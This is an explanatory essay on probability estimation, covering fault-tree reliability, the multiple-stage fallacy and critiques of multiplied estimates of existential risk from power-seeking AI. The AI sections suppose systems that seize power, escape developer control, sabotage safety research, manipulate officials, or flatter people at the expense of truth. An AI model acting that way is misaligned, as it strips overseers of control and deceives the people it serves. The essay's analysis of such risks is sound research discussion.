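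The chain rule uses conditional probabilities, and people's estimates of these also depend on how the question is worded. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that asked four groups about the same death rates in different ways. For heart attacks, people who estimated how many of 100,000 patients die gave a typical answer of 13,011. Others estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies, and their answers implied 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250.

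### One event, three probabilities

Suppose someone moves every probability a tenth of the way towards one half, so that 0.8 becomes 0.77 and 0.05 becomes 0.095. Either caution or random errors could cause this. If an event is rare, someone who misremembers one case in twenty will recall many more non-events as events than events as non-events.

This person now estimates the chance that a town floods in the next decade. A flood requires four steps: a severe storm arrives, it coincides with a high tide, the outer wall fails and the inner wall fails. Each step has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, so the correct probability of a flood is 0.41. The water is equally likely to break in first at any of eight places, so the probability of a flood that starts at a given place is 0.051.

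| Method | Estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the flood as a whole | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Multiply four steps | 0.77 each | 0.35 |
| Add eight places | 0.096 each | 0.77 |

The same mild habit produces three answers, the largest more than twice the smallest. Bar-Hillel's result suggests that the first answer would be higher if the person thought of the flood as four likely steps, because the estimate would then be biased towards 0.8.

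Real estimates of rare causes can be much further off. Slovic and colleagues report a survey in which people estimated the yearly number of American deaths from various causes, after learning that motor vehicles killed about 50,000. The eight rarest causes on the list, which included botulism and fireworks, killed 54 people in total, but the average estimates for them add up to 883. The estimate for heart disease, which killed 738,000, was about 24,000. Adding up estimates for many rare causes can give far too high a total even when people badly underestimate the most common ones.

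Pulling probability estimates towards the middle lowers their product when the steps are likely and raises it when they are unlikely. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, the probability that all three fail is 0.000001. The person in the flood example would estimate 0.059 for each failure and 0.0002 for all three, which is 200 times too high.

The minimum rule uses only the lowest estimate, which tends to be too low. Suppose the right confidence for each of ten claims is 0.9, and an assessor gives each either 0.85 or 0.95 at random. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest will be 0.85 in all but about one case in a thousand.

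People can also be too sure. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. Barrett and colleagues' cyber case has seven components and needs a confidence of about 0.99 in each. The probability that seven independent claims are all true is 0.93 if each has a 0.99 chance of being true, but only 0.11 if each has a 0.73 chance.

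Experts have made similar mistakes. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. Tversky and Kahneman add that people feel more confident when several pieces of information agree, although information often agrees because it overlaps. Assessors may therefore feel most confident in estimates that rest on the least independent evidence.

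### Two components with one unknown failure rate

An unbiased expert can still make a statistical error that Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out in 1981. Suppose a plant installs two pumps of a new type that share no causes of failure, but engineers don't know how reliable the type is. They think it equally likely that such a pump fails on one start in a thousand or one in a hundred. The error is to square the average, 0.0055, which gives a probability of about 0.00003 that both pumps fail.

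The correct figure is higher, at about 0.00005. This is the average of the probability that both pumps fail if the type is good, 0.000001, and the probability if it is bad, 0.0001. Multiplying the averages ignores the fact that one pump's failure is evidence about the type. Once one pump has failed, the type is probably bad, and the probability that the second pump fails rises from 0.0055 to about 0.0092.

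As in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs, the chance of a joint failure is the mean of the squared failure probability, which exceeds the square of the mean by the variance. In their formula, the variance comes from some inputs being more difficult than others, and testing the programs doesn't remove those differences. Here it comes from the engineers not knowing which type of pump they have, so a few thousand test starts would almost eliminate it.

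Nuclear analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution. Suppose its 95th percentile is ten times its median. On the scale of natural logarithms, the 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is

σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40.

For a lognormal distribution, the mean of the square divided by the square of the mean is e^(σ²), which here is about 7.1. If the median failure probability is 0.0001, the mean is about 0.00027. Squaring the mean gives 0.00000007 for the joint failure of two components that share the rate, but the correct value is 0.0000005. Squaring the median gives a value 50 times too low. For three such components, cubing the mean gives a value about 360 times too low.

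The ratio depends heavily on how wide the uncertainty is. If the 95th percentile is only three times the median, the ratio for two components is about 1.6. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, 20 to 50 per cent of true values fell outside. If the rate actually has a one in ten chance of exceeding ten times the median, rather than the estimated one in twenty, the ratio rises from 7 to about 25.

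None of this applies if the uncertainties are separate and independent. Suppose the plant buys its pumps from two unrelated manufacturers, and each type is equally likely to have a failure probability of 0.001 or 0.01. There are four equally likely combinations, and the average probability of a joint failure is

(0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 + 0.0001)/4 = 0.00003025,

which is exactly 0.0055 squared. Deng (2018) observes that nuclear risk calculations show the same thing: without shared uncertainty, using the mean of each input gives approximately the right mean for the whole model. A computer simulation can hide the error, because it may draw a separate random failure rate for each of two identical pumps. It should draw one rate and use it for both.

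Shared uncertainty matters much less for a series arrangement. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means even if the components share a rate, so the sum rule still gives a valid upper limit. But the total is more uncertain, because two identical pumps are either both better than expected or both worse.

Ignoring shared uncertainty also matters less once the fault tree includes common-cause failures. With a beta factor of 0.1 and the lognormal rate above, shared causes disable both pumps with probability 0.000027, which is a tenth of the mean and involves no squaring. Correcting the independent failures for shared uncertainty then raises the total by only about 1 per cent. The sevenfold error arises when an analyst assumes the pumps have no common cause of failure and multiplies their mean failure probabilities.

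When one person estimates every part, that person's judgment can also be a shared unknown. Suppose an expert says that each of four safeguards has a 0.1 chance of failing. It is equally likely that the expert is right and that the expert is overconfident and all four chances are really 0.3. The average for each safeguard is 0.2, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.0016. But if the safeguards fail independently once their true failure probabilities are known, the chance that all four fail is (0.0001 + 0.0081)/2 = 0.0041, more than twice as high. The lower figure would be right if four experts each judged one safeguard and their errors were independent. Independent errors are less likely if the experts all trained in the same place.

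## Do estimates of AI risk that multiply steps come out too low?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the event into six steps, judged the probability of each himself and multiplied the results to get about 5 per cent. Critics argue that this method gives answers that are too low. The chain rule makes the multiplication exact for any events, so the dispute is over whether people can supply the conditional probabilities it needs and whether disaster requires every step.

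### Six premises and three sets of numbers

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Six premises lead from such systems to an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

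In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to estimate the probability of the same premises. Reviewers of the report also gave estimates. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with the superforecasters' medians and the estimates of one of the more worried reviewers.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Worried reviewer |
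|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 80% |
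| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 30% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises. He treats the numbers as rough. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and high-end guesses for the premises gave about 40 per cent. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reported getting 3 per cent from the same argument before looking at Carlsmith's figures, then revised this to about 4 per cent.

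Multiplying six steps doesn't always give a low answer, since the worried reviewer reached 30 per cent that way. But the method could still bias everyone's estimates downward, including that reviewer's.

### If the first two premises are already true

If a reader treats the first two premises as certain, the estimate becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 per cent. The same calculation gives 51 per cent with the worried reviewer's figures and 0.3 per cent with the superforecasters' medians.

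By late 2026 this is a natural way to read the argument. AI agents carry out long software tasks by themselves, AI systems outperform the best humans at some scientific work, and developers spend heavily to build more capable agents. In an online discussion of Carlsmith's second premise, one participant proposed $1 billion of spending a year as a test of "strong incentives" and could hardly imagine a definition that had not already been met. Another gave the premise a probability of only 90 to 95 per cent, arguing that by the time APS systems are feasible, a design that lacks one of the three properties, such as strategic awareness, might be more competitive.

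The first premise is close to true for some kinds of task, but the definition leaves room for disagreement about how much power those tasks bring. In October, METR's reviewers still judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

Removing the two factors is correct only if the other four stay the same, and they may not. Carlsmith argues that rapid progress leaves people less time to learn from small failures before large ones, so the evidence that confirms the first premise could also raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth. Good behaviour by current systems could lower the probability of the third. His 2021 judgments imply the 9.9 per cent figure for someone who has learned only that the first two premises are true.

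### Why the superforecasters' numbers do not multiply

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, with a product of 42 per cent against his 21 per cent. They gave the last three far lower ones, with a product of 0.5 per cent against his 25 per cent. They disagreed with him about whether people would contain a dangerous system and whether losing power to AI would ruin the future. Carlsmith did not change his mind much after reading the written reviews, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters whose record on such long-term questions is less proven.

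Their overall probability that all six premises are true was 1 per cent, about five times the product of their median probabilities for the individual premises. The gap could arise even if everyone multiplied correctly.

| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Forecaster B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Forecaster C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

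Every forecaster is consistent, yet the medians for the steps multiply to 0.04, while the median for both steps together is 0.18. The gap would go the other way if C had answered 0.9 twice, because the medians for the steps would then multiply to 0.81 and the median for both would still be 0.18. The two methods always agree if the forecasters come in the same order on every step, because the same person then gives the median answer every time. Rounding may also contribute to the gap, since a forecaster who thinks a risk is well below 1 per cent may still write 1 per cent.

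Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters broader questions. They gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product is 2.4 per cent, with the same reservation about medians. That is higher than the 1 per cent for Carlsmith's argument, as one would expect if splitting an event into steps makes it look less likely. But the broader question also allows 130 more years and any route to catastrophe, so the difference is only weak evidence that splitting lowers estimates.

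### Trump's six stages and the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages in the race and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each. Six even chances multiply to 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75 per cent.

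Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, called this an instance of the "multiple-stage fallacy" and described three errors behind it. People multiply separate probabilities when they need conditional ones, or they condition but adjust too little for the earlier stages having happened. They forget that an event can happen without every stage on the list. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities to stages. A long enough list therefore makes anything look improbable, and a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

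The conditioning error fits Silver's estimate well. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably more popular than most people thought, and winning also brings advantages. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* puts the turning point no later than January 2016, by which time Trump had lasted long enough for the party's rules to favour him. Silver's list also included a stage that Trump could skip, a fight at the convention. Arbital notes that he avoided it by winning enough delegates beforehand.

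Yudkowsky split the markets' figure into roughly a 90 per cent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80 per cent chance that he would then win the convention. He observed that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without the markets, especially to anyone who had read that events people rate as 90 per cent likely usually happen less often than that.

One famous failure is weak evidence about a method, because anyone looking for examples would pick a case where it failed. An event with a true probability of 2 per cent still happens one time in fifty. The contrast between 25 and 75 per cent is stronger evidence because it tests what Silver's figures implied once Trump had passed four stages. But the market odds also reflected the latest polls and which rivals were left.

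### Six steps in two possible worlds

Suppose an event requires six steps, and the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to them. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 in a favourable world and 0.1 in an unfavourable one, and the steps are independent within each world. An analyst who doesn't know which world it is makes the conditioning error by giving each step the average probability, 0.5, and multiplying to get 1.6 per cent.

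The correct answer averages the two products instead:

(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶)/2 = 0.266.

The event is 17 times as likely as the analyst thinks. As with the two pumps of an unknown type, each success is evidence about all the remaining steps. The next table shows that evidence at each step.

| Steps passed so far | Chance that the world is favourable | Chance of passing the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
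| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The six numbers in the last column multiply to 0.266, so correct conditioning removes the error completely. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two steps is 0.81, whereas an analyst who kept using 0.5 for each step would get 0.25. These figures happen to be close to those for Trump.

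The estimate is still too low if the analyst conditions only partway. An analyst who realises that success at one step is evidence about the later ones, but raises their probabilities only to 0.7, gets 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or 8.4 per cent, less than a third of the right answer. Yudkowsky thinks this error is hard to avoid, because people who imagine a surprise change their views less than people who experience one.

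The error grows with the difference between the worlds. If the steps had probabilities of 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other, the correct answer would be 2.5 per cent, not far above 1.6. The objection to an estimate is therefore strongest when a single unknown, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, would greatly change the probabilities of most steps.

### Can a careful estimate escape the charge?

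Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen at death is one day revived. Kaufman replied beneath the post that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps. He had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman also rejects the suggestion that he was looking for a low number. He had wanted cryonics to work, chose in advance the probability that would persuade him to sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded it.

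Kaufman defends the method as a forecasting tool because someone who estimates a large, uncertain event directly has little to go on, and thinking through the steps helps to counter over-optimistic planning. The experiments on marbles and bags support him to some extent, since people tend to overestimate the probability of a conjunction when they judge it by intuition. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that the top forecasters used such decompositions all the time.

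Calling the probabilities conditional does not prove them right. Another commenter pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that someone develops a way to revive people. It is hard to believe that anyone could trace every such connection in an estimate with about thirty probabilities.

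The name "fallacy" can mislead critics into rejecting an argument for having several steps, without finding a wrong number. A fair critic should name the step whose probability is too low given the earlier ones, or describe a route to the event that avoids a step.

Carlsmith discusses each of the errors Yudkowsky describes. He accepts that an existential catastrophe could happen without all six premises, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or accidentally deployed one that didn't look attractive. So if his six numbers are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. In a later exchange he said he didn't see such exceptions making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 per cent, which is more than his extra percentage point or two allows for.

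He also condensed the argument to three premises to test whether the number mattered. He gave a 65 per cent chance that APS systems become feasible, 35 per cent that unsafe ones are much easier to build, and 20 per cent that they then cause a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6 per cent, slightly below the original result, so using fewer steps did not raise his estimate. But he had grown used to the six premises by then and doubted that the exercise removed much bias. A better test would give the long and short versions to separate groups.

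### When survival has to pass every step

Nate Soares, whose list of requirements for surviving AGI appeared earlier, would reverse the argument and treat survival as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the report clear and well reasoned but its 5 per cent estimate "much too low".

Soares's own estimate still multiplies the probabilities of steps towards disaster. He gave 85 per cent to the arrival of APS systems by 2070, 95 per cent to something like Carlsmith's premise about difficulty, and 95 per cent to catastrophe once people deploy unsafe systems, which multiply to 77 per cent. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from Soares's views about the world. He expects governments and companies to respond badly to warnings. He also thinks there may be little warning,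 because few systems would be capable enough to do serious damage but still weak enough for people to correct.

Turning the argument round can help by showing that a step could come true in several ways. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems do great damage. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did so would be 65 per cent, which happens to match Carlsmith's figure. With thirty developers it would be 96 per cent. The chance would rise more slowly with the number of developers if they shared methods and rules. A reader who pictures one typical developer could easily underestimate it.

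The multiple-stage fallacy can also make estimates of risk too high, when an argument multiplies the conditions for survival. If the six steps in the two-world example are things that humanity must get right, multiplying their average probabilities gives a 98.4 per cent chance of disaster, when the correct figure is 73.4 per cent. Longer lists make the error easier to commit. If the true probability of survival is 0.9 and someone divides it into 24 conditions, giving each one 0.95 sounds generous, but the product is only 0.29. To reach 0.9, the conditions would need an average probability of about 0.996, each assessed on the assumption that the earlier ones are met.

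Such figures may be reasonable if one ability meets many of the conditions. A program that creates pictures has to draw hands and birds correctly and choose pleasing colours. Training on many pictures improves all of these together, so it would have been a mistake to treat them as separate problems and conclude that no program would solve them all. Safety may or may not work the same way, and a catastrophic mistake is harder to correct on the next attempt than a mistake in a picture.

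Adding the probabilities of different routes to disaster can exaggerate the risk through double counting. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a powerful system has harmful goals, which could lead it to escape its developer's control, sabotage safety research or manipulate officials. If each route has an overall probability of 20 per cent, adding them gives 60 per cent. But all three require harmful goals, so the chance of at least one cannot exceed 30 per cent. If the routes are independent once the system has harmful goals, that chance is 29 per cent.

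Discussants in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought that Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, but they did not want to replace it with one in which survival requires every condition to hold. That seems right, but calculating the risk both ways is still a useful check, because any difference between the results indicates a missing route or an inconsistent number.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

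Much of this dispute remains even when both sides know about the fallacy, as a recent exchange shows. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in detail and checked his understanding of the estimate's five stages with the blogger.

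| What could prevent catastrophe, given that the earlier things did not | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes able to seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods, and developers use them | 70% | 30% |
| People notice dangerous behaviour, shut the systems down and ban them | 60% | 40% |
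| Even advanced AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The last column multiplies to 2.6 per cent. The arrangement is redundant, like Cappelen and colleagues' layers of safety, so the answer is too low if the estimates miss any positive dependence between the steps. Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism in *What are the odds?*, arguing that relations between Cappelen and colleagues' layers make doom more likely.

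Bentham's Bulldog expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy and answered that each estimate already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Trump's early victories made his later ones very likely, but the blogger thinks better methods would still have a good chance of working if ordinary training failed. If that is right, a long list of uncertain steps is a legitimate reason for doubt, because five steps that are each 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would all happen only 59 per cent of the time.

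Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful but thinks the blogger conditioned too little. He particularly objects to the advice to take an "outside view" of each step, which means judging it by general experience instead of its details. By the fourth stage, the analyst is supposed to imagine a world where two kinds of safety work have already failed, and general experience is little help in judging such a world.

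Harms illustrates the danger with a deliberately bad argument. To survive a century of superhuman AI, humanity must survive every year of it. Someone with no special knowledge of 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99 per cent, and do the same for every other year. Multiplying these gives a 37 per cent chance of survival and a 63 per cent chance of doom. But if humanity reaches 2093, it will have survived decades of superhuman AI, presumably for reasons that would also protect it that year. Ignoring this makes the risk look too high, because survival is the outcome that requires every step in this example.

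How much conditioning matters to the blogger's estimate depends on why ordinary training would fail. Harms argues that rewarding AI systems for answers people like teaches them to please people, even at the expense of the truth or people's real interests. If so, other methods that rely on human approval could fail for the same reason, and people might not notice because the system would look friendly. Suppose the third and fourth safeguards would then each have a 40 per cent chance of working, instead of 70 and 60. The product rises to 7.8 per cent, three times the original estimate. If ordinary training fails only because developers do too little of it, the original numbers are easier to defend.

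Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. Humans could use an obedient system to commit an atrocity, one hostile system could do irreparable harm even if most others were safe, or people could gradually lose control through economic competition. The blogger had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8 per cent, so the total risk from AI could be as high as 10.6 per cent on these two figures. Anyone who quotes 2.6 per cent should say that it covers only misalignment.

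Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree most about how to interpret today's models. Bentham's Bulldog regards them as friendly and takes this as a sign that training works. Harms thinks that no existing model is truly aligned and that most look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. A shorter list of stages would not resolve this disagreement. After a reader corrected him, Harms conceded that Bentham's Bulldog may have used "human feedback" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. If so, part of Harms's criticism rests on a misreading.

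### Bates's simulated 1.6 per cent

All these estimates give one number for each step. To include the uncertainty about those numbers, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate each step of a version of Carlsmith's argument that had no deadline and assumed that someone builds AGI. It then simulated 5,000 worlds. For each world, it picked an answer to every step at random from the survey and multiplied the answers, which could come from different people.

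About half of the worlds had a risk below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent had a risk of at least 50 per cent. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 per cent. The explanation given is that one very low probability makes the whole product small, and the other probabilities can't raise it again because none can exceed 1.

That is true of a single world but not of the average over worlds. A step whose probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 halves the product on average, just as a step known to be 0.5 would. Because the simulation draws each step's probability independently, uncertainty about the steps makes low-risk worlds more common without lowering the average risk.

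Bates got the lower figure by using the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds for all n worlds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Critics replied with examples about coins. Suppose a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 per cent of the time or one that does so 98 per cent of the time. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 per cent. Over many such games the player would win a quarter of the time, which is the ordinary average of the two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent, so someone who relied on it would turn down bets that would make money on average.

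Bates's simulation produces 5,000 possible worlds, and the probability of an event across them is the ordinary average of its probability in each, which is about 9.6 per cent. The geometric mean has respectable defenders as a way to combine several forecasters' opinions about one event, but that is a different task.

Mixing the answers of different people creates a second problem. Suppose the survey had only two respondents, one who gave every step 0.9 and one who gave every step 0.1. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53 per cent and one in a million, which average 26.6 per cent. If the computer instead picks one of the two respondents at random for each step, the average falls to 1.6 per cent, which matches Bates's headline only by coincidence. Picking separately for each step repeats the analyst's error from the two-world example.

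Real respondents are less extreme, but some are more pessimistic than others at every step. In the small sample of people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. Bates also found more correlation in the survey than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step. After a commenter suggested keeping each person's answers together, Bates reported the results of doing so, which let us compare the two problems.

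| How the survey answers are combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Different people's answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowers the ordinary average by a factor of 1.8. Changing to the geometric mean lowers it by another factor of six, so most of the reduction comes from the change of average. Even someone who prefers the geometric mean for pooling opinions should take it across the products of each person's own answers, which gives 2.3 per cent.

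Bates's main claim was about the spread of possible risks, and much of it holds despite the objections to the average. Respondents disagreed widely, so many simulated worlds have a very low risk and a few have a very high one. But the spread depends on the same mixing, and on a single model in which catastrophe requires every step. One critic expected a survey built on Soares's list of requirements to produce much higher risks, but thought those would probably be too high. Bates agreed that the choice of model needed a separate study.

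The survey is also a modest test of the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents estimated the overall risk as well as the probability of each step, and Bates found that the products of the steps roughly matched the overall estimates. If splitting the argument had made catastrophe look much less likely, the products should have been clearly lower. But the same people gave both sets of estimates and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

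## How does the form decide what to fix first?

Two people who agree on the probability of every part of a risk can still disagree about which part to improve, because the value of an improvement depends on how the parts combine.

### One set of numbers, three orders of priority

Suppose safeguards A, B and C fail with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and engineers can halve one of these probabilities. The table shows the resulting risk under three rules.

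| Improvement | Product rule (redundant) | Sum rule (series) | Weakest link (series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Halve A | 0.00025 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Halve B | 0.00025 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Halve C | 0.00025 | 0.605 | 0.5 |

Under the product rule, halving any factor halves the risk, so the engineers should choose the one that is cheapest to halve. Under the sum rule, halving the largest term reduces the risk most. The sum overstates the risk here, but the exact figures for independent failures give the same order. Under the weakest-link rule, only work on A reduces the risk, and only until A's failure probability drops to 0.1, when B becomes equally weak. This order is right against an informed attacker with one attempt.

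When safeguards are redundant, the one to fix first can be the strongest rather than the weakest. If the failures of all three safeguards are perfectly dependent, the probability that they all fail together is 0.01, the lowest of their individual failure probabilities. In that case, only improving C, the strongest safeguard, lowers the risk.

What to fix first also depends on whether engineers can halve a failure probability or lower it by a fixed amount. Under the product rule, taking 0.005 off C's failure probability halves the risk, while taking 0.005 off A's lowers the risk by 1 per cent.

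### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose that the safeguards are redundant and otherwise independent, but a shared cause with probability 0.001 defeats all three. The total risk is about 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015. Halving one safeguard's own failure probability lowers this to 0.00125, a cut of about 17 per cent. Halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to 0.001, a cut of about 33 per cent. Even halving all three safeguards' own failure probabilities cuts the total by only about 29 per cent.

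The shared cause comes first here because it is more probable than the separate failure of all three safeguards. Once engineers have halved its probability, the two are equally likely, and halving either one again would reduce the risk by the same amount. The same reasoning would favour work on poor generalisation, the most widely shared weakness in Dung and Mai's table of alignment techniques, if that weakness is probable enough.

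### Importance measures

Engineers rank the parts of large fault trees with importance measures. One measure, proposed by the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum in 1969, is the system's failure probability if a part is certain to fail minus the system's failure probability if that part is certain to work. For independent parts, this equals the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the states of the other parts leave it to determine whether the system fails. C is critical when A and B have both failed and the shared cause has not occurred, so its Birnbaum value is about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Multiplying this value by any reduction in C's failure probability gives the reduction in total risk.

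A part's Fussell–Vesely measure is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the part has failed, given that the system has failed. The minimal cut sets here are the shared cause alone, which accounts for two thirds of the risk, and {A, B, C}, which accounts for one third. Halving a part's failure probability lowers the total risk by half the part's Fussell–Vesely value, which gives the 33 and 17 per cent above.

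| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk if the event is certain, as a multiple of the present risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails (0.5) | 0.001 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| B fails (0.1) | 0.005 | 0.33 | 4 |
| C fails (0.01) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 34 |
| Shared cause (0.001) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 667 |

The last column shows a third measure, risk achievement worth. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends it for deciding which parts to keep reliable through maintenance. To choose improvements, the paper uses risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if a part never failed. The two measures can give different priorities. Making any one of A, B or C perfectly reliable would remove a third of the risk, but losing C would multiply the risk by 34, while losing A would raise it by only a third.

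Rausand's *Component Importance* compares importance measures for two independent components. Birnbaum's measure ranks the less reliable component first when they are in series and the more reliable one first when they are in parallel, although perfecting either parallel component would bring the same benefit. PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, part of a software manual, recommends Birnbaum's measure when the same effort lowers every part's failure probability by the same amount. This condition seldom holds for a very reliable part, because its few remaining failures tend to be the hardest to prevent.

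An example in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) shows how the two measures differ. A system has two redundant lines, each with a pump and a valve. Over 24 hours, a pump fails with probability 0.069 and a valve with probability 0.047. Their Birnbaum values are almost equal, so lowering a pump's or a valve's failure probability by 0.01 reduces the system's failure probability by about the same amount. (The paper's table gives 0.116 for both, but its formula gives 0.107 for a pump and 0.105 for a valve.) The Fussell–Vesely values are 0.61 for a pump and 0.41 for a valve, so halving a pump's failure probability reduces the system's failure probability by about 1.5 times as much as halving a valve's.

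Shared causes complicate both measures. Borgonovo and Smith define Fussell–Vesely importance as the probability that a part has failed, given that the system has failed. For their two lines, this definition gives the same values as the one based on cut sets. For the three safeguards, it gives A a value of 0.67, the same as the shared cause, because A has often failed independently when the shared cause occurs. Yet halving A's failures would cut the risk by only 17 per cent.

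Rausand warns that the usual definition of Birnbaum's measure requires independent components. The table meets this condition because it lists the shared cause as a separate event. But suppose an analyst's records show only whether C failed, not why. The system fails in 13.6 per cent of the cases where C has failed and in none where C works. The difference of 0.136 is almost three times C's Birnbaum value of 0.05, because the shared cause is sometimes what made C fail. Borgonovo and Smith use this kind of comparison to estimate the measure from simulations, and leave common-cause failures to later work. Other researchers have extended Birnbaum's measure to dependent components, according to *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024).

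Ranking parts one at a time can also hide the importance of a group. Suppose a plant has 100 valves in 50 redundant pairs, and the failure of each pair accounts for 0.4 per cent of the total risk, so each valve has a Fussell–Vesely value of 0.004. If the plant relaxes maintenance on all the valves and their failure probabilities double, each pair becomes four times as likely to fail, and the total risk rises by 60 per cent.

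*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the NRC, describes any choice of threshold for classing parts as highly important as partly arbitrary. Some analysts at the time required a Fussell–Vesely value above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2, or a much higher value of either one, but others used different thresholds. The committee preferred to calculate a decision's effect on the total risk where possible. That seems right, since the total includes the effect of changing several parts at once.

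### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the product rule to spending on much larger risks. They describe three layers of defence: prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global one. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

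p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g is the probability that it then gets past response, and e is the probability that it then gets past resilience.

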